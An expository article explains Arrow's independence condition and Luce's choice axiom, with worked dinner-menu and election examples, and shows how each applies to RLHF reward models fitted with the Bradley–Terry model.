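# Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives and Luce's choice axiom in preference models

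## How do reward models turn people's comparisons into scores?

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) refers to two different conditions in the theory of choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed one in 1950 for rules that combine many people's rankings into one collective ranking. It requires that whether the collective ranking puts *a* above *b* depend only on how each person ranks *a* against *b*. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the other, Luce's axiom, in 1959 for the probabilities with which people choose. It requires the odds of choosing *a* over *b* to be the same whatever other options are available. Both conditions have since appeared in research on chatbots, which developers train partly on comparisons made by many people. To use those comparisons, developers train a reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score.

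### The training pipeline

A language model first learns to imitate a very large body of text, including the bad parts. Developers then have to steer it towards answers that people want. Nobody knows how to write that behaviour down as a formula, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better once they see both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which showed the better behaviour, typically in three to five seconds. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare, and the researchers left the pairs judged impossible to compare out of the data. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical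 scores.

OpenAI used the same approach to make GPT-3 follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to copy. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm tuned the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" at large.

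Current practice still follows this outline. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, an annotator typically sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and developers who collect longer rankings often split them into pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as other sources of labels besides lay annotators.

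Fitting the reward model is the step that matters most for the two conditions. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training data contain no correct scores, only records of which response an annotator chose. To learn scores from these choices, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so equal scores predict an even split and a one-point gap predicts a split of about 73 to 27.

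During training, the reward model's current scores imply a probability for the annotator's choice in each recorded comparison, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A comparison adds about 0.1 to the loss if the scores gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if they gave it 0.1. The algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, mostly by raising the scores of chosen responses and lowering the scores of rejected ones. As Zhao points out, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 7 has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

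Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 60 choose response A. The loss is lowest when the scores predict a 60 per cent chance of A being chosen, which takes a score gap of about 0.41. The fit is the same whether 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are unsure and lean slightly towards A, because the data are pooled and the loss does not depend on who made each choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would justify this procedure. Each response has a single underlying value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total, and the biases follow a particular bell-shaped distribution across annotators. Under these assumptions, the only randomness is in which annotator gets the question. Halpern and colleagues conclude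 that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model settles the disagreement by a rule the developers may never have consciously chosen, rather than measuring a shared opinion through noise.

Real datasets have far fewer comparisons per response than the example with 100 annotators. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. There, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in only one comparison. To score it sensibly, the network must rely on features that the response shares with others, as it must for responses that no annotator has seen. Because the same network parameters produce every score, a comparison between two responses can also change the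 score of a third.

In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the tuning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*βr*), where *r* is its score and *β* sets how strongly tuning favours high scores. If the two responses from before, with their gap of 0.41, start out equally probable, then with *β* = 1 the tuned model gives them in the ratio 60 to 40, matching the annotators' choices. With *β* = 10 the ratio is about 58 to 1, so a modest majority among annotators can become near-unanimity in the chatbot's responses. The size of the gaps therefore matters in tuning with a penalty, although Sun and colleagues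 argue that later optimisation needs only the *order* of the scores to be right. Their claim holds if a developer instead samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Menus, profiles and rules

Both conditions need a little vocabulary, and a household that orders dinner together is enough to supply it. Five housemates have the following tastes.

| | Nadia | Tom | Priya | Luis | Grete |
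|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | curry | curry | pizza | pizza | soup |
| 2nd | pizza | soup | soup | curry | pizza |
| 3rd | soup | pizza | curry | soup | curry |

A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion, such as all three dishes tonight or only curry and pizza tomorrow. The whole table is a *profile*, the list of every person's ranking. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns any possible profile into one collective ranking or choice. For example, the housemates might rank the dishes by how many people put them first. Curry and pizza would then tie with two each, and soup would come last.

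A *choice probability* is the chance that a chooser picks a given option from a given menu. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a person drawn at random from a population. If we draw one housemate at random and offer the full menu, the probability of pizza is two in five. If we offer only curry and pizza, it rises to three in five, because Grete, who would have had soup, prefers pizza to curry.

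Soup can now affect the comparison between pizza and curry in two ways. If the restaurant stops serving soup, the odds of pizza against curry go from 2:2 to 3:2, even though no housemate has changed their mind. Luce's axiom rules this out, so the random housemate does not satisfy it. If soup stays on the menu but Grete now ranks pizza first, curry second and soup third, pizza has three first places to curry's two. The collective ranking goes from a tie to a win for pizza, even though nobody has changed their mind about pizza against curry. Arrow's condition rules this out, so counting first places does not satisfy it. The two cases are easy to confuse because a third dish affects the comparison in both, but the first changes the menu and the second changes the profile.

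The vocabulary fits reward modelling loosely. The options are the possible responses to a prompt, and the menu is the set of responses an annotator chooses from, usually just two. This limits what the data can show, because Luce's axiom is about what happens when a menu grows or shrinks, and Bakshi and colleagues observe that votes between two answers can test only the axiom's consequence for pairs. The profile would be every annotator's ranking of every response, but nobody collects all of that, and the dataset contains only some of the pairwise comparisons. The aggregation rule is the fitting procedure, if the order of the fitted scores is read as the collective ranking. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's work to RLHF in roughly this way, with the people who give feedback as the voters. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment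 as a Maximal Lottery*, treat the tuned language model as the outcome, rather than the ranking by fitted scores, so the rule maps a profile to a probability distribution over responses.

### Four places to ask about irrelevant alternatives

A claim that "RLHF" satisfies or violates a condition is therefore incomplete until we know which of at least four parts of the pipeline it is about.

It is an empirical question whether adding a third response changes people's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, and the answer does not depend on reward models. Xu and colleagues think it does change the odds for text, because almost any message has near-equivalents that split its support, as "cat" and "feline" would split the votes of cat lovers.

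Arrow's condition applies to the next step, the fitting procedure that turns comparisons into scores. To test it, one holds fixed what everybody thinks about responses A and B, changes what some of them think about C, fits the reward model again, and checks whether A and B have swapped places. A single trained reward model is not enough for this test, which compares the scores fitted to two sets of opinions.

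After training, A and B each have a fitted score. If one uses these scores to predict choices in the usual way, the predicted odds of A against B depend only on those two scores. The predictions therefore satisfy Luce's axiom whether or not the annotators' choices did. For example, scores that reproduce the housemates' 3:2 split between pizza and curry still predict 3:2 when soup is on the menu, although the true odds are then even.

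Finally, the tuned language model produces responses with certain probabilities, which need not have the same properties as the scores. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties may still lead to a tuned model without them, and the jump from 60:40 to 58:1 shows how much tuning alone can change.

Two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind and their university co-authors use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) for different properties, which makes them seem to contradict each other. Xu and colleagues write that current RLHF algorithms rest on models that assume IIA, and they blame the assumption for reward models that go wrong when annotators choose from longer lists of options. They mean Luce's axiom, which the fitted scores satisfy by construction. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write that RLHF violates IIA, and they report an experiment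 in which the tuned model's favourite colour changes once a third colour enters the comparisons. They mean Arrow's condition, and their complaint is about how RLHF combines people's rankings. They noticed the apparent conflict and explain in an appendix that different fields use the name for very different properties. Each paper is right about the condition it defines, and both claims can be true of the same reward model.

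## What does Arrow's condition require of a rule that combines rankings?

Arrow's condition requires an aggregation rule to keep the group's ranking of two options the same when the menu stays fixed and people change only where they rank a third option. Counting first places violates this condition, as the housemates' dinner showed, but deciding each pair of dishes by majority vote satisfies it. Three of the five housemates prefer pizza to curry, so pizza beats curry wherever anyone ranks soup.

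### The exact condition

Write *R*ᵢ for person *i*'s ranking, with ties allowed, *R* = (*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) for the profile, and *f*(*R*) for the collective ranking that the rule produces. Arrow's condition is then:

> For any two options *a* and *b* and any two profiles *R* and *R*′ on the same menu, if each *R*ᵢ orders *a* and *b* as *R*′ᵢ does, then *f*(*R*) orders *a* and *b* as *f*(*R*′) does.

This pairwise form is now standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Arrow's original version, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), required the collective choice from a set *S* to be the same in two profiles whenever each person ranks the members of *S* the same way in both. The two versions are equivalent if the group always chooses the member of *S* it ranks highest. Arrow's version implies the pairwise one because *S* can contain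 only *a* and *b*. The pairwise version implies Arrow's because the top member of a larger *S* cannot change unless the collective ranking of some pair in *S* changes.

The two profiles must match on whether each person prefers *a*, prefers *b* or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against a shorter formula based only on whether each person ranks *a* at least as high as *b*. Under that formula, someone who moves from indifference to preferring a reform over the status quo counts as unchanged. A group then couldn't adopt a rule that keeps the status quo when everyone is indifferent and switches to the reform when everyone prefers it.

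The condition also allows a rule to rank two pairs of options differently when people's preferences follow the same pattern in both. Suppose one proposal would transfer money from a rich Peter to a poor Paul, and another would transfer money from a poor Peter to a rich Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, but the rule may rank the first transfer above no transfer and the second below it. The condition only requires that the rule's ranking of the *same* two options not change while everyone's preferences between them stay the same.

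### What the condition does in Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to menus of at least three options. No aggregation rule for such a menu satisfies all five premises in the table, although any four are compatible, as the examples in the last column show. The Borda count, in the bottom row, adds up how many rivals each person ranks below an option, then ranks the options by these totals.

| Premise | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this premise |
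|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles every possible profile | Majority voting on each pair, used only by an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences |
| Collective ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on each pair |
| Unanimity | If everybody prefers *a* to *b*, the rule puts *a* above *b* | One fixed ranking, whatever people think |
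| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every profile | Copying Nadia's ranking |
| Arrow's condition | Only people's comparisons of *a* and *b* affect how the rule ranks *a* against *b* | The Borda count |

Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a common scale, such as the temperature of porridge, and, in either direction from their favourite, each person likes an option less the further away it is. Without that restriction, majority preferences can form a cycle. If three people rank three options *ABC*, *BCA* and *CAB*, majorities prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*.

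In Arrow's theorem, the independence condition requires a rule to work pair by pair. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, proves that a rule satisfies the condition exactly when the result for each pair depends only on people's comparisons of that pair. Such a rule need not count votes equally or require a simple majority. But if everyone compares two options the same way in two profiles (sets of individual rankings), the rule must give the same result for those options in both.

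Suppose only Nadia and Tom are choosing, and in some profile Nadia prefers curry to pizza, Tom prefers pizza to curry, and the rule puts curry above pizza. By Arrow's condition, the rule must put curry above pizza whenever Nadia and Tom have these preferences between the two, wherever they place soup. Now let Nadia rank curry, pizza, soup, and let Tom rank pizza, soup, curry. The rule again puts curry above pizza, and it puts pizza above soup because both of them prefer pizza to soup. Since the result must be a ranking, curry also goes above soup. Nadia prefers curry to soup and Tom prefers soup to curry, so by Arrow's condition the rule must put curry above soup whenever they disagree in this way.

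Similar profiles extend Nadia's power to every pair of dishes, which makes her a dictator. Declaring a tie whenever the two disagree does not help, because in the same profile curry would tie with pizza and pizza would rank above soup, so curry would again rank above soup against Tom's wishes. Arrow worked through the two-person case in this way and stated that the result holds for any number of people. In 1950 he derived unanimity rather than assuming it, using his independence condition and two weaker premises, that rising in people's rankings never hurts an option and that no collective comparison is fixed in advance.

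This argument doesn't apply to the Borda count, which can settle the same disagreement differently in different profiles. With Nadia's and Tom's rankings as above, pizza wins three pairwise comparisons and curry wins two, so the Borda count places pizza above curry, as Tom prefers. If Nadia instead ranks curry, soup, pizza and Tom ranks pizza, curry, soup, curry wins three and pizza wins two, so curry is placed above pizza, as Nadia prefers. Each of them still ranks curry and pizza in the same order as before, and only the position of soup has changed.

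### The deleted candidate

Arrow defended his condition with a story about an election. Each voter hands in a ranked list of all the candidates, and then one candidate dies. Arrow thought the organisers should delete the dead candidate's name from every list and apply their procedure to the remaining names. Otherwise the result could depend on whether the candidate happened to die before or after polling day.

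He then gave an example in which a method common in clubs violates the condition. Two voters rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Each voter's first choice gets four points, the second three, the third two and the last one. This produces the same ranking as the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it, because every candidate gets just one extra point per voter. Candidate *x* wins. If *y* drops out and the club counts again, *x* and *z* tie, even though all three voters prefer *x* to *y*. The table gives the totals, and its last row is not in Arrow's example.

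| | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four candidates, original rankings | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| *y* deleted, with 3, 2 and 1 points for the places left | 7 | – | 7 | 4 |
| *y* still standing, but the first two voters now rank *y* last | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

Arrow's example removes one candidate while the voters and their opinions stay the same. His formal condition concerns changes in voters' rankings when the candidates stay the same. In the bottom row, all four candidates remain, but two voters rank *y* lower. No voter has changed their ranking of *x* against *z*, yet *x*'s win has become a tie with *z*. The bottom row therefore shows a violation of Arrow's condition, which the deletion alone does not.

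Arrow drew this distinction himself shortly after the example. He wrote that his independence condition applies when the set of options is fixed and people's rankings vary. A different premise, that the rule always produces a collective ranking, covers the case where the options vary and the rankings stay fixed.

Later writers disagreed about whether Arrow had confused the two conditions. Blin called the example unrelated to the condition, noted that Charles Plott and Bengt Hansson had both noticed this, and thought "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" would be a more accurate name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds that the example doesn't illustrate the condition, since it is natural to imagine that everybody's preferences stay the same after the candidate dies. It reports that Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another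 one, and that Bordes and Tideman took the opposite view in 1991. Ray, also writing in 1973, distinguished several conditions that had similar names, including, as Blin notes, one of Luce's.

The story does bear on the formal condition, because the club can handle the death in two ways. It can strike *y* from the existing collective ranking. Candidate *x* then still beats *z* by 10 to 8, but only because of where the voters placed the dead candidate, since *x* and *z* would have tied if the first two voters had put *y* last. Or the club can recount without *y*, so that opinions of *y* no longer matter, but then *x* only ties with *z*. The Borda count therefore cannot provide both things Arrow wanted, which were one collective ranking that would serve for every menu and a choice from each menu that depended only on opinions of the options on it.

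The two readings are equivalent if we also assume that, after a deletion, the rule uses only the shortened lists and ranks the remaining options as it would if everybody had instead moved the deleted option to the bottom. The Borda count and the count of first places both behave this way, which is why the lower two rows of the table both show a tie between *x* and *z*. A rule that satisfies Arrow's condition then never reorders the remaining options after a deletion, because moving an option to the bottom doesn't change how anybody ranks the others relative to each other.

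Conversely, a rule satisfies Arrow's condition if deleting options never changes the order of those that remain. If two profiles agree on *a* and *b*, deleting every other option from both leaves identical lists, so the rule must rank *a* and *b* the same way in both. Since the deletions didn't change their order, the rule must also have ranked them the same way in the original profiles.

Without the assumption, a rule can satisfy Arrow's condition on every menu and still reorder the remaining options when one is removed. Suppose the housemates copy Nadia's ranking when there are three dishes and Tom's when there are two. Arrow's condition holds on each menu, since the result for any pair depends only on how one person ranks that pair. But Nadia ranks pizza above soup and Tom ranks soup above pizza, so the group's ranking of the two reverses when the restaurant runs out of curry.

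Blin also considers the case where people's preferences themselves depend on the menu, so that deleting an option changes the profile as well. He adapts an example from Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who plays safe and asks for steak rather than spaghetti. On hearing that the kitchen also serves lobster, the diner takes this as a sign of quality and asks for spaghetti. The switch may be sensible, and because the diner's own comparison of steak and spaghetti has changed, Arrow's condition allows the collective comparison to change too.

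Current work still conflates the two readings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards that rank language models by several measures, and treat each measure as a voter. They ranked 15 models on one benchmark's history questions by their average place on accuracy, speed and output length. Adding a sixteenth model, Llama-2, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had outranked before. They found such reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects and described them as violations of the benchmark analogue of "IIA", although their formal definition of IIA compares two profiles and adds no models.

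Their conclusion is nevertheless right for this method, because ranking by average place is a form of the Borda count. If Llama-2 had been on the list from the start and had come last on all three measures, the other 15 models would have kept their places. Moving it from last place to its real positions changes the profile and reverses the collective order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, although each measure still ranks those two as before. The same inference could fail for a method that does not treat a missing model like one in last place.

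### The case for the condition

The main argument for Arrow's condition is that it lets a group compare two options without knowing what people think of any others. Under a rule that satisfies it, the five housemates can decide between pizza and curry by each saying which of the two they prefer. The Borda count also requires everyone's opinion of every other dish on the list, and somebody has to decide which dishes to list, which can affect the result. Nobody could list all of a chatbot's possible responses, let alone ask people to rank them.

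Arrow made a related argument in the 1963 edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He thought that a group could ideally observe people's preferences among the options available to it, but could not observe their preferences among unavailable ones. This supports ignoring unavailable options, but for each pair the condition also excludes opinions about every *available* third option. Gerry Mackie had pointed out this gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the American presidential election of 2000. It seems right to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush without asking what voters think of Abraham Lincoln. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as their opinions of the other two.

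Opinions about third options can also matter to a fair decision. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Mark Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires knowing how each of them compares the present division with a third option, in which they swap baskets. A rule that favours envy-free divisions will therefore sometimes violate Arrow's condition. Critics also argue that opinions about third options reveal how strongly people prefer *a* to *b*.

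Ian Little objected in 1952 to linking the results for different profiles. He argued that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new collective ranking, but he saw no reason for it to resemble the old one in any particular way. Arrow could reply that a group has to choose its rule before it knows what its members want, so it has reason to care how the rule would behave in profiles that may never occur. That is a good reason to demand a rule that can handle many profiles, but it doesn't by itself show that the results must match pair by pair, which is what Little disputed.

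Blin thinks the strongest argument for Arrow's condition comes from strategic voting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four candidates *A*, *B*, *C*, *D*, and two others rank them *B*, *A*, *C*, *D*. If the places from first to last earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, *B* beats *A* by 11 to 10. If the first voter dishonestly ranks *B* last, *B* drops to 9 points and *A* wins, although the order of *A* and *B* is unchanged on all three ballots. A rule that satisfied Arrow's condition would rank *A* and *B* the same way in both cases, so this trick would not work.

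Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that only a dictatorship can fully prevent strategic voting when there are at least three options and people may hold any preferences. Satterthwaite also showed that the voting procedures under which nobody gains by lying correspond one to one with the rules that satisfy unanimity and Arrow's condition, which are dictatorships by Arrow's theorem. If preferences are single-peaked, some non-dictatorial procedures also give nobody a reason to lie.

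## What does Luce's axiom require, and how much of it is in Bradley–Terry?

Luce's axiom concerns the probabilities with which one chooser picks from different menus, whereas Arrow's condition concerns a collective ranking. The chooser can be one person who does not always pick the same thing, or a person drawn at random from a group, like the random housemate.

### From the axiom to weights

Write *P*(*a*, *A*) for the probability that the chooser picks option *a* from menu *A*, and *P*(*B*, *A*) for the probability that the pick from *A* is one of the options in a smaller menu *B*. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state the axiom in the form Luce used in 1957:

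> *P*(*a*, *A*) = *P*(*a*, *B*) × *P*(*B*, *A*) whenever *a* is in *B* and *B* is part of *A*.

Under Luce's axiom, it is as if the chooser first narrowed *A* down to *B* and then chose from *B* as if it were the whole menu. The random housemate does not choose this way. The housemate picks curry or pizza from the full menu with probability 4/5, and picks pizza from those two alone with probability 3/5. The axiom therefore requires the probability of pizza on the full menu to be 4/5 × 3/5 = 0.48, but it is 0.40.

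The version with constant odds follows from this equation. If *a* and *b* are both in *B*, dividing the equation for *a* by the equation for *b* cancels *P*(*B*, *A*), so the odds of *a* over *b* are the same in *A* as in *B*. Conversely, if going from *B* to *A* leaves all the odds within *B* unchanged, every probability in *B* must shrink by the same factor. These probabilities add up to one before shrinking and to *P*(*B*, *A*) afterwards, so the factor is *P*(*B*, *A*), which gives the axiom. Lambrecht (2020), in *Independence of Alternatives in ranking models*, credits Breitmoser with showing the converse in 2019.

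Both halves assume that the chooser picks every option on a menu with some positive probability, since odds involving a zero probability may be undefined. Lambrecht remarks that this makes "irrelevant alternatives" an odd name, because an option with a real chance of being picked is not irrelevant in the everyday sense.

Luce's main theorem turns the axiom into a formula. Suppose there are finitely many options, and let *U* be the menu that contains all of them. Give each option the weight *w*(*a*) = *P*(*a*, *U*). For any smaller menu *A*, the axiom then gives *w*(*a*) = *P*(*a*, *A*) × *P*(*A*, *U*), and *P*(*A*, *U*) is the sum of the weights of the options in *A*. Dividing by that sum, we get

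> *P*(*a*, *A*) = *w*(*a*) / (the sum of *w*(*b*) over every *b* in *A*).

Each option has one weight, the same on every menu, and its probability of being chosen is its share of the menu's total weight. Any set of positive weights gives probabilities that satisfy the axiom, because the odds of *a* over *b* are *w*(*a*) to *w*(*b*) on every menu that contains both.

The argument works even though nobody could offer an annotator every possible response to a prompt. We can pick one reference option *r* and define the weight *w*(*a*) as the odds of *a* over *r* when those two are the whole menu. By the axiom, adding *r* to a menu that contains *a* and *b* doesn't change the odds of *a* over *b*. Those odds equal the odds of *a* over *r* divided by the odds of *b* over *r*, which is *w*(*a*)/*w*(*b*), as before.

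Since the weights are positive, we can write each one as an exponentiated score, *w*(*a*) = exp(*s*(*a*)). The formula becomes

> *P*(*a*, *A*) = exp(*s*(*a*)) / (the sum of exp(*s*(*b*)) over every *b* in *A*).

Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax function. Doubling every weight adds the same constant to every score and changes no probability. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores likewise leaves its preference probabilities unchanged.

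Suppose a diner has weights of 9 for curry, 3 for pizza and 1 for soup, which correspond to scores of about 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Offered all three, the diner picks curry 69 per cent of the time, pizza 23 per cent and soup 8 per cent. If the restaurant stops serving soup, curry rises to 75 per cent and pizza to 25. Soup's share is split between the other two in their existing ratio of 3 to 1. Critics of the axiom have mostly attacked this proportional sharing, since the people who choose an option may all have the same second choice.

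### Where the weights could come from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed another theory of choice in 1927. Each time a person chooses, each option's value to them is a fixed score plus random noise, and they pick the option with the highest value. Thurstone assumed that the noise followed a normal distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives Holman and Marley's proof that if the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution instead, Thurstone's theory makes exactly the same predictions as Luce's axiom.

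The proof is easiest to follow with alarm clocks. Each dish has a clock that rings at a random time, at an average rate equal to the dish's weight, and the diner takes the dish whose clock rings first. Together the three clocks ring at a rate of 13, and curry's clock contributes 9, so it rings first with probability 9/13, which matches Luce's formula. In symbols, a clock's ringing time is *Y*/*w*, where *w* is the dish's weight and *Y* follows the standard exponential distribution. The earliest ring has the largest value of −ln(*Y*/*w*), which equals ln *w* − ln *Y*. Here ln *w* is the dish's score and −ln *Y* follows a Gumbel distribution, so taking the dish whose clock rings first is the same as taking the dish with the largest sum of score and Gumbel noise.

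Yellott showed that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise makes Thurstone's theory match the axiom on menus of two and three. If all the menus are pairs, other distributions work too, because a choice between two options depends only on the difference between their noise terms, and several noise distributions produce the same distribution of differences. Yellott found these alternatives unappealing.

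In reward modelling, Sun and colleagues interpret the noise as annotators' personal biases. Independent biases that follow a Gumbel distribution give the Bradley–Terry model, while normally distributed biases give Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for Bradley–Terry to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience, which are weaker reasons than evidence about how the biases are distributed.

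Yellott offered an argument of principle for Gumbel noise. In his example, a person chooses one drink from coffee, tea and milk, first with one serving of each and then with *k* identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Under Luce's formula it is, because all three weights are multiplied by *k*. Yellott proved that, among models with independent noise of the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. However, the argument duplicates every option equally, so it doesn't support the axiom when only one option has near-copies.

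### What remains when every menu is a pair

The Bradley–Terry model is Luce's formula for a menu of two:

> *P*(*a* over *b*) = *w*(*a*) / (*w*(*a*) + *w*(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)))).

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the reward "scale-free" under the Bradley–Terry model because only differences between rewards matter. This is a mistake, because only the zero point is arbitrary. If *a* beats *b* with probability 0.75, doubling all the rewards would raise the probability to 0.90.

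Luce's axiom places no restriction on pairwise choices alone, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them does not mean assuming the axiom about them. The axiom compares the odds of *a* over *b* in different menus, and the only two-item menu that contains both is the pair itself. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, call the axiom "vacuous for binary choice". Even someone who chooses curry over pizza, pizza over soup and soup over curry 90 per cent of the time each does not violate it, as long as they never choose from all three at once.

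If somebody does offer all three, the axiom reaches back and restricts the pairs. Within the menu of three, the odds of curry over soup must equal the odds of curry over pizza times the odds of pizza over soup, because the probability of pizza cancels out. That is mere arithmetic. The axiom adds that each of these odds is the same when the two dishes are the whole menu, so the pairs must satisfy

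> odds of *a* over *c* = (odds of *a* over *b*) × (odds of *b* over *c*).

This is the product rule, which Bakshi and colleagues call the axiom's "pairwise face". The circular chooser violates it. The first two odds are each 9 to 1, so under the rule the odds of curry over soup should be 81 to 1, but they are 1 to 9.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm state the rule in terms of cycles. If someone chooses once from each of the three pairs, the probability of choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* must equal the probability of the reverse cycle, *b* over *a*, *c* over *b* and *a* over *c*. The rule allows such inconsistent choices as long as the two cycles are equally likely.

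For positive pairwise probabilities, the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to the product rule. The model implies the rule because the score difference between *a* and *c* is the difference between *a* and *b* plus the difference between *b* and *c*, and adding score differences multiplies the odds. Conversely, if the probabilities satisfy the rule, let the score *s* of each option be the logarithm of its odds over a fixed reference option. The log-odds of *a* over *b* are then *s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*), as Bradley–Terry requires.

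The rule is stronger than transitivity because it gives an exact probability. Suppose the diner picks curry over pizza and pizza over soup with probability 0.75 each. Both odds are 3 to 1, so the odds of curry over soup must be 9 to 1, a probability of 0.900. Thurstone's model with normal noise has a similar rule, but it adds distances on the normal curve. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.674 standard deviations, and two such gaps add up to 1.349, which gives a probability of 0.911. Yellott also discusses a model that the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which each option has a threshold that a fluctuating level of excitation must exceed. Its rule gives a probability of 0.875 for curry over soup.

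The first two numbers, 0.900 and 0.911, are so close that pairwise votes can hardly separate them. Even if the two probabilities of 0.75 were known exactly, the gap would reach two standard errors only after about 2,800 votes between curry and soup. Luce printed a table in 1959 to show how closely the two models agree on pairs. The models differ more when all three dishes are on the menu.

| | Luce's axiom (Gumbel noise) | Normal noise |
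|---|---|---|
| Curry over pizza, pair only | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Pizza over soup, pair only | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Curry over soup, pair only | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Curry, from all three | 0.692 | 0.715 |
| Pizza, from all three | 0.231 | 0.232 |
| Soup, from all three | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Odds of pizza over soup, from all three | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Under normal noise, adding curry to the menu raises the odds of pizza over soup from 3 to about 4.3, although the values of pizza and soup do not depend on curry. Curry's value is usually high, so pizza or soup needs an exceptionally high value to win. Under normal noise, such values quickly become rare, which reduces soup's chances proportionally more than pizza's because soup starts lower. Under Gumbel noise, the odds stay at 3 because the higher of the pizza and soup values is independent of which dish has it.

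Luce's axiom therefore requires more than that the values of *a* and *b* stay the same when other options are added or removed. Lambrecht shows this with a property called "independence of alternatives", which requires the probability that *a* *ranks* above *b* to be the same whatever else the chooser has to rank. Both noise models have this property. If the diner ranks all three dishes by value, pizza comes above soup 75 per cent of the time under either model. Luce said in words that adding or removing options should not affect the comparison of two others, and Lambrecht thinks this property matches that statement better than the axiom does. The United States Chess Federation bases its ratings on the Gumbel model, and the international federation bases its ratings on the normal one. Lambrecht suggests it would be strange to say that irrelevant players make no difference under American ratings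 but do under international ones.

When real choices break the product rule, a Bradley–Terry model still produces scores, but they are a compromise. In the dinner profile, three of the five housemates prefer pizza to curry, three prefer curry to soup and three prefer pizza to soup, so the probability of each preference is 0.60. Under the product rule, the first two probabilities imply odds of 9 to 4 for pizza over soup, or a probability of 0.69. A model fitted to equal numbers of choices from each pair predicts about 0.57 for the first two preferences and 0.63 for the third, instead of 0.60 for all three.

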